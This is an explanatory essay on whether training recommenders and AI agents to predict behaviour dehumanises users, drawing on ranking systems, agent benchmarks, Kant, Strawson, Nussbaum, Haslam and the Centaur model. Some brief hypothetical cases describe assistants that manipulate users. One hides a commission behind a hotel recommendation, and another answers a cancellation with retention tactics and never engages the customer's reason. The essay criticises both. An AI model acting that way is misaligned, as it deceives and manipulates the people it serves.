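# Whether optimising AI to predict behaviour dehumanises users, and which objectives could preserve their agency

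## What does it mean to optimise an AI system to predict its users?

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order what a person sees online, such as the videos on a home page, the posts in a social feed or the products beside a search. Most large ones predict how likely a person is to click on, watch, buy or reply to each candidate item, and those predictions largely determine what appears on the screen. This behaviour is usually called engagement, meaning the amount of observable use a product gets, measured in clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement.

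Critics object that AI systems optimised to predict their users treat people as objects to forecast rather than as agents with their own reasons. Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on what "optimised to predict" means, and the phrase covers different things that are worth distinguishing.

### Objectives, losses and proxies

The developers of a video feed that ranks by watch time, for example, start with records of which thumbnails viewers saw, whether they clicked, and how long they watched. A model uses facts about a viewer and a video to predict how long that viewer will watch. If it predicts four minutes and the viewer watches for six, the error is two minutes. A formula called a loss combines such errors into a single score, for instance by averaging their squares. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. The goal of this process, here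 the smallest error, is the training objective. A training objective that rewards a system for correctly forecasting what a person will do is called a behavioural prediction objective.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a working system in which one model finds candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking model learns from impressions, which are single showings of a video to one person, and it weights each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) shows that the model learns the total time watched divided by the number of impressions that nobody clicked. This equals E(T)/(1 − p), where E(T) is the expected watch time per impression and p is the share of impressions that people click. Because people click only about one impression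 in a hundred, the result is close to E(T). For example, if 1,000 impressions yield 10 clicks of 300 seconds each, the true average is 3 seconds per impression, and the model's figure is 3,000/990, or about 3.03.

Training produces a model that forecasts watch time, and a separate rule then sorts the videos by that forecast and shows the highest. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the engineers' description of the final ranking as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". The loss rewards accurate forecasts, and would do so equally if the feed put the videos with the lowest predicted watch time first. The sorting rule is what favours more watching. A company can optimise either one more strongly without changing the other, but the two interact once the feed's choices shape the behaviour that the model learns from next. This interaction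 makes steering possible, which means improving a prediction score by changing the people predicted instead of learning more about them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which a platform can have an "objective", starting with the terms in the ranking formula. Above those are the measures used to decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two of testing, the targets a team must meet over six to twelve months, and company-wide figures such as revenue or daily users. The claim that a platform maximises clicks could therefore be true at only one of these levels.

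Watch time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what viewers want. A viewer might want amusement, company or an understanding of linear algebra, and viewing logs don't record any of these. In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. A model could predict that viewer's behaviour to the second even though the viewer wasted the time.

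### Three jobs for one forecast

Suppose a model estimates that a viewer has an 8 per cent chance of clicking on a guitar lesson. The app might use that figure to load the opening seconds in advance, or show it beside the lesson and let the viewer decide what to make of it. In both cases the prediction informs a choice without recommending one, much as a weather forecast does.

The same predicted chance of a click can also serve as a proxy for what is good for the viewer. A feed might place the lesson above a news clip with a 3 per cent chance because its designers assume that people click on what benefits them. How well that ranking serves viewers depends on how closely clicks match benefit, and a more accurate click model does not make them match more closely.

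The predicted chance of a click can also help someone else get something from the viewer. If a guitar teacher pays 50 pence per click, an 8 per cent chance makes the ad slot worth 4 pence on average, and the platform can sell it to the advertiser with the highest expected payment. A shop could also test a dozen headlines on the model and show this viewer the one most likely to work. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) distinguishes recommenders that mainly prompt purchases or bookings from those that suggest things to watch, hear or read. Sun writes that platforms trying to drive transactions draw on people's cognitive biases and on devices such as time-limited offers.

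The click model is the same in all these cases, so a critic who inspected only its training code could not tell which job it was doing. In practice, one feed often combines them. The social network X's published description of its For You feed (X, 2026) lists fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. A single model estimates the probability of each action for every candidate post. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and adds up the results. The highest-scoring posts go on to the next stage, and another component blends in the advertisements.

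The weights set how much each predicted action counts towards a post's score, which is a judgement separate from the prediction itself. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. For a post with a 2 per cent chance of drawing a reply, the reply's contribution to the score falls from 0.27 to 0.10, although the prediction is unchanged. Outsiders can rarely trace such decisions in full. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the company's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points at which it relied on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release.

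### From ratings to behaviour

Early research on recommendation relied heavily on explicit ratings. A person gave some films star ratings, and the system predicted the ratings that person would give to others. According to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a comparative history of software that promised to act for its users, researchers had argued by the early 2010s that behavioural signals are more plentiful than ratings, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, and reflect what people do instead of what they say.

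According to YouTube's 2021 account, in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Its personal recommendations later relied on clicks, which favoured videos with misleading thumbnails, such as one that promised Wimbledon highlights but led to someone talking about the match in their bedroom. So in 2012 the company added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Fortune (2019) described the change as a rebuilding of both the service and the business model. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for it. One is that watch time may be a better sign that a video was worth finishing, and the other is that it converts directly into advertising impressions. Both can be true, in which case YouTube was using the same measure as a proxy for the viewer's good and as a means of selling access to the viewer.

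Other feeds took a similar turn, Instagram and Twitter in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, and the commercial attraction is easy to see. In experiments in 2020 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the following three months average time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. (The ordinary feeds in such comparisons contain much besides predicted engagement, so the whole difference cannot go down to prediction.)

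Ratings later returned in another form. YouTube now asks some viewers to give a video one to five stars and counts only four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so it trained a model to predict what everyone would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues call this "no different in principle" from predicting engagement. Predicting survey answers may be harder, however, since one platform at their workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Training a chat assistant on people's ratings also relies on prediction. Usually, a preference model predicts which of several answers people will rate higher, and its scores then serve as the assistant's reward.

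Personal agents also depend on predicting users, but they use those predictions to act for people rather than to choose what to show them. Meta's Muse, unveiled in September 2026, can send emails, book travel and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI's rival Dots browse, write emails and buy things through any accounts the user has connected, and they do so proactively, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). They ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), but otherwise act on an estimate of what the user wants.

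A record of past behaviour cannot supply everything an agent needs to know about a user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, distinguishes details that can be recovered from a person's history, such as a settled habit, from details that only the person can provide, such as the present occasion. Even a correct guess about a need does not settle what the agent may do about it. *HALO* (2026), which sets a test for proactive agents, points out that the same evidence can justify a reminder without permitting a purchase.

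### User agency and its neighbours

Critics fear for user agency, a person's capacity to form their own goals, choose for their own reasons and affect what happens. Someone who opens a video app to learn Portuguese exercises agency when they decide to learn that language, pick a course because its teacher explains the verbs well, and get that course rather than an evening of football clips. Gamba and colleagues study a narrower capacity, the user's influence over how a software agent acts. This covers much of a person's capacity to affect what happens, but little of their capacity to form goals or choose for their own reasons.

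Satisfaction does not guarantee agency. YouTube concedes that a viewer may report being very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but a viewer who believes the video is making choices based on false beliefs. Gamba and colleagues describe a similar problem with email at the institutional level. Spam filtering became much better for ordinary users, but the organised capacity to challenge the filtering rules collapsed, so users lost their say in what reached them.

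Agency is also different from wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes. An app that locked adults out at ten every night might improve their sleep and health while overriding their decisions. A person with full agency may choose a miserable job to serve a cause. Privacy is different from agency too. A feed could run entirely on a person's own phone, send nothing to anyone, and still determine everything that person sees. A patient who tells a doctor everything gives up some privacy but may be better able to choose as a result.

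Having more options does not always give people more power over their feeds, though the number of options is perhaps the most tempting substitute because it is easy to count. Beaupré said that YouTube's desktop home page did better with fewer, larger thumbnails, and that overwhelmed viewers sometimes choose nothing. He is an employee defending a company decision, and he gave no figures. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that the settings that let people adjust their own feeds often have low usage rates. A setting that hardly anyone finds adds an option without giving most people more power over the feed.

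Standard tests of prediction measure none of this directly. The *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) describes the view of participating researchers, who work on proactive agents, that accuracy and task completion do not capture whether an agent respected the user's intent, avoided overreach or supported long-term goals.

### Three strengths of the claim

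To dehumanise someone here means to treat or regard them as lacking distinctively human capacities, above all the capacity to act for reasons. The claim that prediction dehumanises users has three versions, which differ in strength, and people who agree that something is wrong with engagement-driven feeds often hold different versions.

The strongest version of the claim is that prediction dehumanises by its nature, because modelling a person's next click already treats that person as a mechanism, whatever anyone does with the result. On this view, the forecast printed beside a guitar lesson is dehumanising, as is the advertising auction, and the only full remedy is to stop predicting people. The objection also seems to apply to a librarian who guesses which novel a regular visitor will enjoy. Anyone who holds this view must either accept that or explain why a machine's guess is different.

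A middle version of the claim blames hard optimisation. Some forecasting is harmless, but a system under heavy pressure to predict behaviour, or to produce more of the behaviour it predicts, will come to cater to whatever is most predictable in people. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent. A model that learns from behaviour will therefore favour them, even when they diverge from what people want on reflection. Lerman calls this mismatch structural because the systems work as their designers intended, but on signals that diverge from what people value. The paper presents a framework and a research agenda rather than an experiment, and it concerns harm to users' goals and welfare. To conclude that these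 systems dehumanise users, one must also accept that catering only to a person's reflexes treats the person as having nothing else. If this version is right, the remedy is to change what the system optimises for, or to optimise less hard.

The weakest version of the claim is that prediction dehumanises users only when it is used in certain ways. The fault then lies with the rule that sorts by a click model's output, the auction that sells that output, or the agent that spends a user's money based on it, rather than with the model itself. One could leave the model alone and govern what companies do with it. This version is the easiest of the three to believe because it requires only that some uses are bad and others good. Its difficulty is commercial, since the harmful uses help to pay for the models, and a harmless use would help users little if no company had a reason to choose it.

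## What would count as dehumanising a user?

Someone who calls a feed dehumanising might mean that the people who run it think of users as less than human, or that it damages something human in users, whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) calls these the psychological and harms-based approaches, and describes a continuing dispute between them. The dispute matters for software because a ranking model affects people but presumably has no opinion of them.

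Kant, Strawson, Nussbaum and Haslam each described a way of failing to see or treat a person as a person. None of them was writing about recommender systems, so their accounts need some adapting to apply here.

### Kant on using people merely as a means

*The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* gives Immanuel Kant's formula as a requirement to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" allows some uses of people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, and this is acceptable because the driver accepted the fare for their own reasons.

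Kant's example of the lying promise makes it clearer what the formula rules out. Suppose someone borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that they won't. In *Groundwork*, Kant says the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this way of acting. The lender hasn't agreed to the scheme and couldn't knowingly agree to it, because it works only if the lender doesn't know what it is.

A recommender therefore doesn't fail Kant's standard just because a company makes money from it. Viewers can knowingly accept a video service funded by advertising, as newspaper readers have for a long time. A shop's countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads does fail the standard, because it works only on people who believe it, so nobody can knowingly accept it. An assistant fails in the same way if it recommends a hotel for the commission and presents it as the best match for the guest's request.

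In *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues (2022) apply Kant more strictly, arguing that any system whose primary purpose is harvesting personal data treats its users purely as a means of accruing value. That seems too sweeping, since a business can exist to make money and still deal honestly with the people it makes money from. But users' consent doesn't prove that a company treats them as more than a means. Kohl, in *The Pixelated Person*, an introduction to a collection on algorithmic profiling, observes that users consent under vastly unequal power relations, and that their consent legitimises the extraction of value instead of protecting them from it.

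### Strawson on managing people

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether praise and blame could survive the discovery that all behaviour has prior causes. He began with ordinary feelings. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness all respond to what we think other people intend towards us. Strawson called them participant attitudes because they are part of being involved with someone.

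Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We can still feel pity or even some kinds of love for a person we see this way, and we can fight, talk to or negotiate with them, but we "cannot reason with" them.

People naturally take the objective attitude towards a small child or someone with delusions. Strawson thought they could also take it towards ordinary adults, to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy or out of curiosity. So it can't be wrong in every case. Bagnoli (2021) argues in *The objective stance and the boundary problem* that it still always disempowers the other person in a basic sense, because one party adopts it unilaterally and the other loses standing. It therefore needs a justification, though it doesn't entail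 treating anyone as a mere object.

A product team studying a chart of how many users return each week takes the objective attitude for reasons of policy, as a transport planner does when modelling the rush hour. I doubt either wrongs anyone. The worry is about a product whose users are never treated any other way.

A woman might tell a language app's assistant that she is cancelling because the app has dropped its Portuguese grammar course. The assistant could tell her where the course has gone, or admit that it isn't coming back and cancel the subscription. Or it could choose whichever reply has the best record of keeping customers like her, such as a discount or a sympathetic question about her goals. The second approach may be more charming, but it uses her reason for leaving only as a clue to what might make her stay. Strawson argued that someone whose attitude towards another person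 is wholly objective cannot reason with them, and can "at most pretend" to do so.

Designers can dehumanise users even when they mean well. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi distinguishes seeing someone as an object of moral concern from seeing them as a source of claims and demands, writing mainly about those we usually exempt from blame, such as young children and animals. A company that locks adults out of its app at ten every night shows concern for their sleep but gives them no standing to object.

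### Nussbaum's seven features

"Objectification" entered common use through feminist criticism of pornography, and Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, found that people used the word to mean at least seven different things. The table lists them, and its last column applies her definitions to a feed that ranks items by predicted clicks and sells advertising. Some of the resulting judgements are open to argument.

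| Feature | The person is treated as | Does a click-ranked feed meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for someone else's purposes | Yes, where revenue sets the ranking and regard for users doesn't limit it |
| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination | Yes, where clicks count and users' stated decisions don't |
| Inertness | lacking agency, and perhaps activity | In part: the feed depends on activity but ignores the reasons for it |
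| Fungibility | interchangeable with others | Yes, in a thin sense: identical records produce identical forecasts |
| Violability | something one may break or break into | Not through prediction alone |
| Ownership | something one may buy or sell | Not strictly: advertisers buy access to attention |
| Denial of subjectivity | something whose feelings need not count | Yes, unless another signal brings feelings in |

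Nussbaum regards objectification as a loose cluster of features, most of which don't imply one another. People sometimes apply the word when only one feature is present, though more often there are several. In her discussion of Marx, the capitalist denies factory workers autonomy and treats them as replaceable tools, but doesn't treat them as inert, because their value lies in their activity. The same goes for users of a feed that depends on clicks, whose operator can value their activity without caring what they are trying to do.

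Fungibility is harder to judge, since a personalised feed draws finer distinctions between people than any broadcaster could. Kohl still calls "personalisation" something of a misnomer, because the system compares a person with group data and places them in a very small category, where anyone else would get the same treatment. But Kohl also defends generalisation up to a point, arguing that people can't make sense of the world without it. A doctor generalises in a similar way when estimating a patient's risk of heart disease from age, weight and family history, and most patients would want the estimate.

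A company can measure its users' feelings and still deny their subjectivity. Nussbaum notes that using a person well as a tool may require concern for that person's experiences. For example, a company could track when its users feel lonely because lonely people buy more.

Whether it is wrong to treat someone as an object depends on the setting. Nussbaum gives the example of resting your head on a lover's stomach as if it were a pillow, which is harmless if he doesn't mind and you generally treat him as more than a pillow. Using someone as an instrument becomes seriously objectionable when it comes without a wider regard for them as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore interprets Nussbaum as equating dehumanisation only with impermissible objectification.

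A click forecast that only appears beside a video meets few of the criteria on Nussbaum's list. It treats people with the same record alike and leaves out their feelings. The sorting rule, the auction and the missing or ineffective controls introduce instrumentality and the denial of autonomy, which trouble Nussbaum more. Some critics hold that forecasting a person's choices is disrespectful in itself, but that claim needs a further argument.

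### Haslam on seeing people as machines

*Dehumanization*, Haslam's 2006 psychological review, distinguishes two senses of the humanness that a dehumanised person is supposed to lack. The first consists of traits that separate people from animals, such as refinement, self-control and moral sensibility. The second, which Haslam calls human nature, consists of traits that people regard as fundamental whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and individual agency. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits in both senses, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related.

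Haslam defines mechanistic dehumanisation as denying someone human nature, so that the person appears inert, cold, rigid, interchangeable and without agency. It usually comes with indifference rather than hatred, and it can occur in everyday life without any conflict. Undergraduates, for instance, attributed more human nature to themselves than to the average student.

Haslam also connects this outlook to the way people explain behaviour. Research by the psychologist Bertram Malle found that we cite reasons less often, and background causes more often, when we explain other people's actions than when we explain our own. A team that explains a click by the colour of the thumbnail, the hour and the viewer's last five clicks is citing background causes. The explanation might be accurate, but it becomes dehumanising in Haslam's sense if the team comes to think there is nothing more to the viewer,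 and builds a recommender that holds people to their old tastes because the team assumes they can't develop new ones. An assistant would reflect the same outlook if its makers designed it to sort every complaint into a type and ignore its particulars.

The complaint that feeds cater to impulse, which Lerman's work supports, fits Haslam's other category, animalistic dehumanisation, at least as well. In this form, people see others as childlike, lacking self-control and driven by appetite. A designer who assumes that users will always prefer the lurid clip to the lecture they came for is thinking of them more as animals than as machines. Haslam links this form mainly to hostility between groups, usually accompanied by disgust or contempt, but we need not suppose that designers feel either.

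Haslam's approach has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harriet Over, Florence Enock and their colleagues argue that its measures wrongly count the attribution of antisocial traits as a denial of humanity, and Paul Bloom complains that psychologists have stretched the concept of dehumanisation to cover almost any low opinion of others. Bloom's warning also applies to arguments about technology, since a company that thinks its users are lazy hasn't necessarily dehumanised them.

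### Can software dehumanise anyone?

If dehumanising someone means regarding them in a certain way, then a click model cannot do it, because it only maps records to probabilities and holds no view about whether users have reasons. Strawson and Haslam both describe attitudes, so on their accounts the dehumanising party must be someone who can hold one, such as the engineer who chose the objective or the executive who set the target. This psychological approach has the practical merit of keeping responsibility with people, who cannot use it to blame the algorithm.

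On the harms-based approach, an action can dehumanise someone even when nobody involved thinks badly of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mari Mikkola defines an action as dehumanising when it indefensibly sets back a legitimate human interest, such as the ability to set one's own life plan, in a way that amounts to a moral injury. For example, an automated system might close a courier's account and answer each appeal with the same form letter. Its engineers may be considerate people who assumed that another team was reading the appeals. If dehumanisation requires a dehumanising attitude, then the courier has not been dehumanised, which is hard to accept.

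Seymour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the idea of respect. They suggest treating respect as something people and devices do, so that we can ask whether a device behaves respectfully without first deciding whether it has moral capacities. Their example is software that suggests ready-made replies to personal email. It saves the user time, but it also frames answering a friend as a burden and narrows the user's choice of what to write. Designers can show respect or disrespect through such a product, and people can inspect how it behaves even if they can't inspect the designers' attitudes.

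The philosopher David Livingstone Smith raises a serious objection to the harms-based view, which he argues confuses dehumanisation with the harms it causes. When judging software, though, it seems best to separate treatment from blame. A system can treat people in a dehumanising way, by handling them as though they had no reasons of their own, but only the people and companies behind it are answerable for that. Looking for contempt among the staff would miss many of the cases that matter.

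### What dehumanisation is not

Critics of AI often treat several different complaints as one. Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, usually by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. It often overlaps with dehumanisation, as the countdown clock shows, but either can occur without the other. The system that closed the courier's account wasn't meant to influence the courier. A friend who makes you feel guilty about missing a wedding has manipulated you, but still takes your conscience seriously.

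Discrimination concerns how a system treats some people compared with others. Seymour and colleagues point out that a system could be statistically fair because it denied everyone's personhood equally. If the account-closing system ignored what couriers said regardless of their ethnicity, it would no longer discriminate, but it would still ignore them. Conversely, a lender might listen carefully to every applicant and still charge one group more.

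A loss of privacy is also different from dehumanisation. A clinic that leaks its patients' records has wronged them badly, but its doctors may still have listened carefully to them.

Plain error is the easiest thing to confuse with dehumanisation, perhaps because both can be so irritating. If a woman's feed fills with cartoons after her nephew borrows her phone, the system has made a mistake about her. It becomes something worse than a mistake if she keeps correcting it and nothing changes. Greater accuracy doesn't always solve the problem. Seymour and colleagues observe that offering an older passenger a seat may be considerate and yet imply that they can't stand. Even if the passenger does need the seat, they may not want it, and a system that infers the need can still override their wish to manage alone.

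### Feeling dehumanised

The best-known research on how people experience algorithmic judgement concerns decisions about loans and jobs, where more is at stake than in choosing a video. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which people saw hypothetical automated decisions, such as loan outcomes, with different styles of explanation. The title of their paper, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, quotes a participant. Participants worried about arbitrariness, indignity and being judged by generalisations. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when the same person saw several styles, so the researchers found no single style that reliably made people feel justly treated.

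Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, found that people considered a decision about employees less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the identical decision. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. They attributed the difference to a belief that algorithms are reductive, leaving out context and qualities that are hard to count, and so base decisions on less accurate information.

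This is good evidence that people object to being reduced to numbers, but Newman and colleagues measured perceived fairness, and people's belief that they were reduced to a number could be false in a given case. A manager may skim an application in thirty seconds and forget half of it, while a program might take in the applicant's whole account of a career gap and give it proper weight. The applicant could still feel reduced to a number by the program and properly seen by the manager.

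The opposite mistake may be more common with consumer products. The woman who tried to cancel her language app might enjoy the conversation that kept her subscribed. Seymour and colleagues cite early research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which found that people treat interactive systems like people even when they know they aren't. A warm voice can therefore make users feel cared for when the system is only managing them. Many users of a feed never learn how it ranks items, so they have little reason to feel anything about the ranking. Satisfaction surveys will miss both kinds of case.

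Users' feelings matter, because feeling reduced to a percentage is unpleasant and a complaint about it is often the first sign that a system has ignored something. But finding out whether the complaint is right requires examining the system.

### A working test

The four accounts differ in many ways, but reasons are important in all of them. The victim of Kant's lying promise cannot weigh it knowing that it is false. Strawson's objective attitude rules out reasoning with someone, Nussbaum's denial of autonomy disregards a person's self-determination, and Haslam's mechanistic outlook explains behaviour by causes when it should be explained by reasons. This suggests testing any system that predicts its users by whether it leaves room for their reasons and responds to them.

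Leaving room means that people can find out enough about what is going on to form a view, and can express that view and act on it. If a feed gives a viewer no way to say "no football until my exam is over", it leaves no room for the viewer's reason for avoiding football, however well it predicts their interest in it.

A feed responds to a viewer's reason when the content of that reason changes what the feed does. One could test this by varying the reason while holding the viewer's predicted clicks fixed. If she asks for no football before her exam, the clips should stop and then return afterwards. If she says she has gone off football for good, they should stay away. A feed that treats both messages as the same small fall in the probability of a click records her behaviour but does not respond to what she meant. Neither does one that uses the news of her exam to time an advertisement for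 energy drinks.

A system can respond to a user's reasons without doing what the user asks. An assistant that declines to help someone email their boss at midnight, explains why, and listens to the answer may show that person more respect than one that sends the email at once. How far it may then insist is disputed. Seymour and colleagues contrast a Kantian view, on which a system shouldn't override a user's explicit choice even when it looks mistaken, with an ethic of care that might sometimes put the user's needs ahead of their stated wishes. The test doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does count against a system that overrides people without letting them argue back.

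How much room a system should leave for users to change the outcome depends on the stakes. A music app that guesses the next song needs little more than a working skip button. A system that can close a courier's account needs a person or system that can understand the courier's explanation and reopen the account because of it. A librarian who guesses which novel a regular visitor will like doesn't dehumanise her, because if the visitor says that her mother has just died and she would rather not read anything sad, the librarian looks for another book.

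## Does predicting people mean no longer treating them as agents?

A librarian can guess a reader's taste and still listen to her. Some critics think a machine built to predict people cannot do both, because forecasting a person's choices already means treating them as a thing. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) writes that forecasting people's futures like the weather treats them "as inert objects, not as agents who have a say in their future".

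Behind this there seems to be an argument with four premises, though critics rarely set it out in full:

1. A system optimised to predict a person represents that person only as a source of regularities.
2. Such a representation leaves out the person's reasons and their power to do otherwise.
3. Whatever the representation leaves out, the person's treatment will ignore.
4. Treating someone in that way dehumanises them.

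If all four premises are true, prediction dehumanises people by its nature, and no change in how companies use their forecasts would help. The argument fails if any one premise is false.

### Can a forecast include someone's reasons?

Some theorists hold that machine predictions bypass people's reasons. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) reports that the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy calls this "data behaviorism", meaning the production of knowledge about what people will prefer or do from data alone, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. Razinsky adds that self-understanding differs in kind from even the most detailed profile. Unlike a profile, we care about what happens to us and keep reinterpreting it.

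King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, illustrates the difference with an example. Sara, an American in her late twenties, has just bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. A shop could find several thousand people with the same age, income and purchases, observe that most plan to visit an outdoor pool, and conclude that Sara does too. Or it could reach the same conclusion by asking what her purchases are for, since swimsuits are for swimming, sunglasses suggest the outdoors, and only a chlorinated pool explains the shampoo.

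Both methods reach the same conclusion, but only the second involves trying to make sense of Sara. The first, which King calls the statistical stance, treats her as a bundle of features and infers the missing one from similar bundles. King calls the resulting guess about her aims presumptuous because it rests mainly on the aims of people who resemble her. King makes this objection while allowing that the statistical method may be the more accurate of the two.

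The other method is a version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett's main argument for the stance is that it predicts well. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines a Martian who predicts events on Earth by calculating the movements of particles, and a human who overhears a woman on the phone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, and can't see how the human did it.

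If Dennett is right, training an AI to predict people need not stop it from representing their reasons. Those reasons are among the best clues to what people will do, so a system might learn to represent them because doing so reduces its errors. Whether this happens in practice is partly an empirical question.

### The evidence from Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The loss counted only errors in predicting participants' responses, so the objective was almost purely to predict behaviour.

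The researchers then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. This means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with about 57 per cent (e^−0.56) for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one experiment, and it still did so when a task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets.

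One part of the study supports Dennett's side. In an experiment on consumer choice, participants saw how four experts had rated two products and chose the one they preferred. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. It suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. As a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that weighed the number of positive ratings together with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

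That formula reads like someone's reasons: more of the experts liked this one, and so did the best of them. A participant could recognise it as their own thinking or say it was wrong.

Critics doubt that Centaur uses anything of this kind. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the order of people's earlier choices. Centaur beat those models even when the researchers gave it no task, and lost to them on some tasks when it had no record of past choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four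 tasks. It did better with the real instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them completely.

Researchers also disagree about how Centaur behaves when it makes a whole series of choices by itself. Binz and colleagues found that it acted much like people in the three tasks they simulated, whereas *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that its behaviour systematically diverges from that of people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

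Much of the debate over Centaur is about whether it explains the human mind, but how it makes its predictions matters more here. The critics' experiments are quite damaging on that point, because they show that a system can predict people well by relying on their habits while taking little account of what they were trying to do. This is how the dehumanisation argument says such systems work.

But the argument fails unless every system optimised for prediction represents people *only* in this way. The formula for the expert ratings suggests otherwise, as does a separate study by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They had language models write out an explanation of people's risky choices before predicting them, and rewarded correct predictions. The models predicted well and produced good explanations. This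 doesn't prove that the models used people's reasons, because the explanations may have had little effect on the predictions, but it makes it hard to maintain that a prediction objective prevents models from using them.

What a model represents about its users probably depends on what it has to predict. A feed that can predict someone's next click from their last five doesn't need a deeper representation of that user, but an assistant probably needs one to work out what someone means by "somewhere quiet for Mum's birthday".

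### Does being predictable make someone less free?

Another part of the argument is that a predictive model leaves out people's power to do otherwise. Véliz, quoted in Pennington's *in case of ai vs free will* (2022), says that respecting people includes acknowledging their "ability to change themselves and their circumstances". She goes further in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, writing that accurate forecasts of people's fates bring us closer to "turning human beings into things". Her extreme case is jailing someone, which makes it easy to predict where they will be tomorrow.

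The philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people can be both predictable and free. He imagines a visit from a friend he knows to be honest and wealthy. Hume is as sure that the friend won't stab him to steal his silver inkstand as he is that a new and solid house won't fall down. Yet the friend is free, in Hume's sense, because he can act or not act as he chooses. Hume can predict what the friend will do because he knows the friend's character, and the actions we most readily call someone's own are those that come from their character. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume pointed out that mad people behave less regularly than wise ones, though nobody thinks this makes them freer.

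The prisoner and the friend are both predictable, but only the prisoner has had his options taken away. The friend just has an option he doesn't want to use. So an accurate forecast can't show by itself that someone has lost their freedom, though I think Véliz is right that it can be a reason to check. If a company suddenly gets much better at predicting its customers, we should ask whether it has learned more about them or left them with fewer options.

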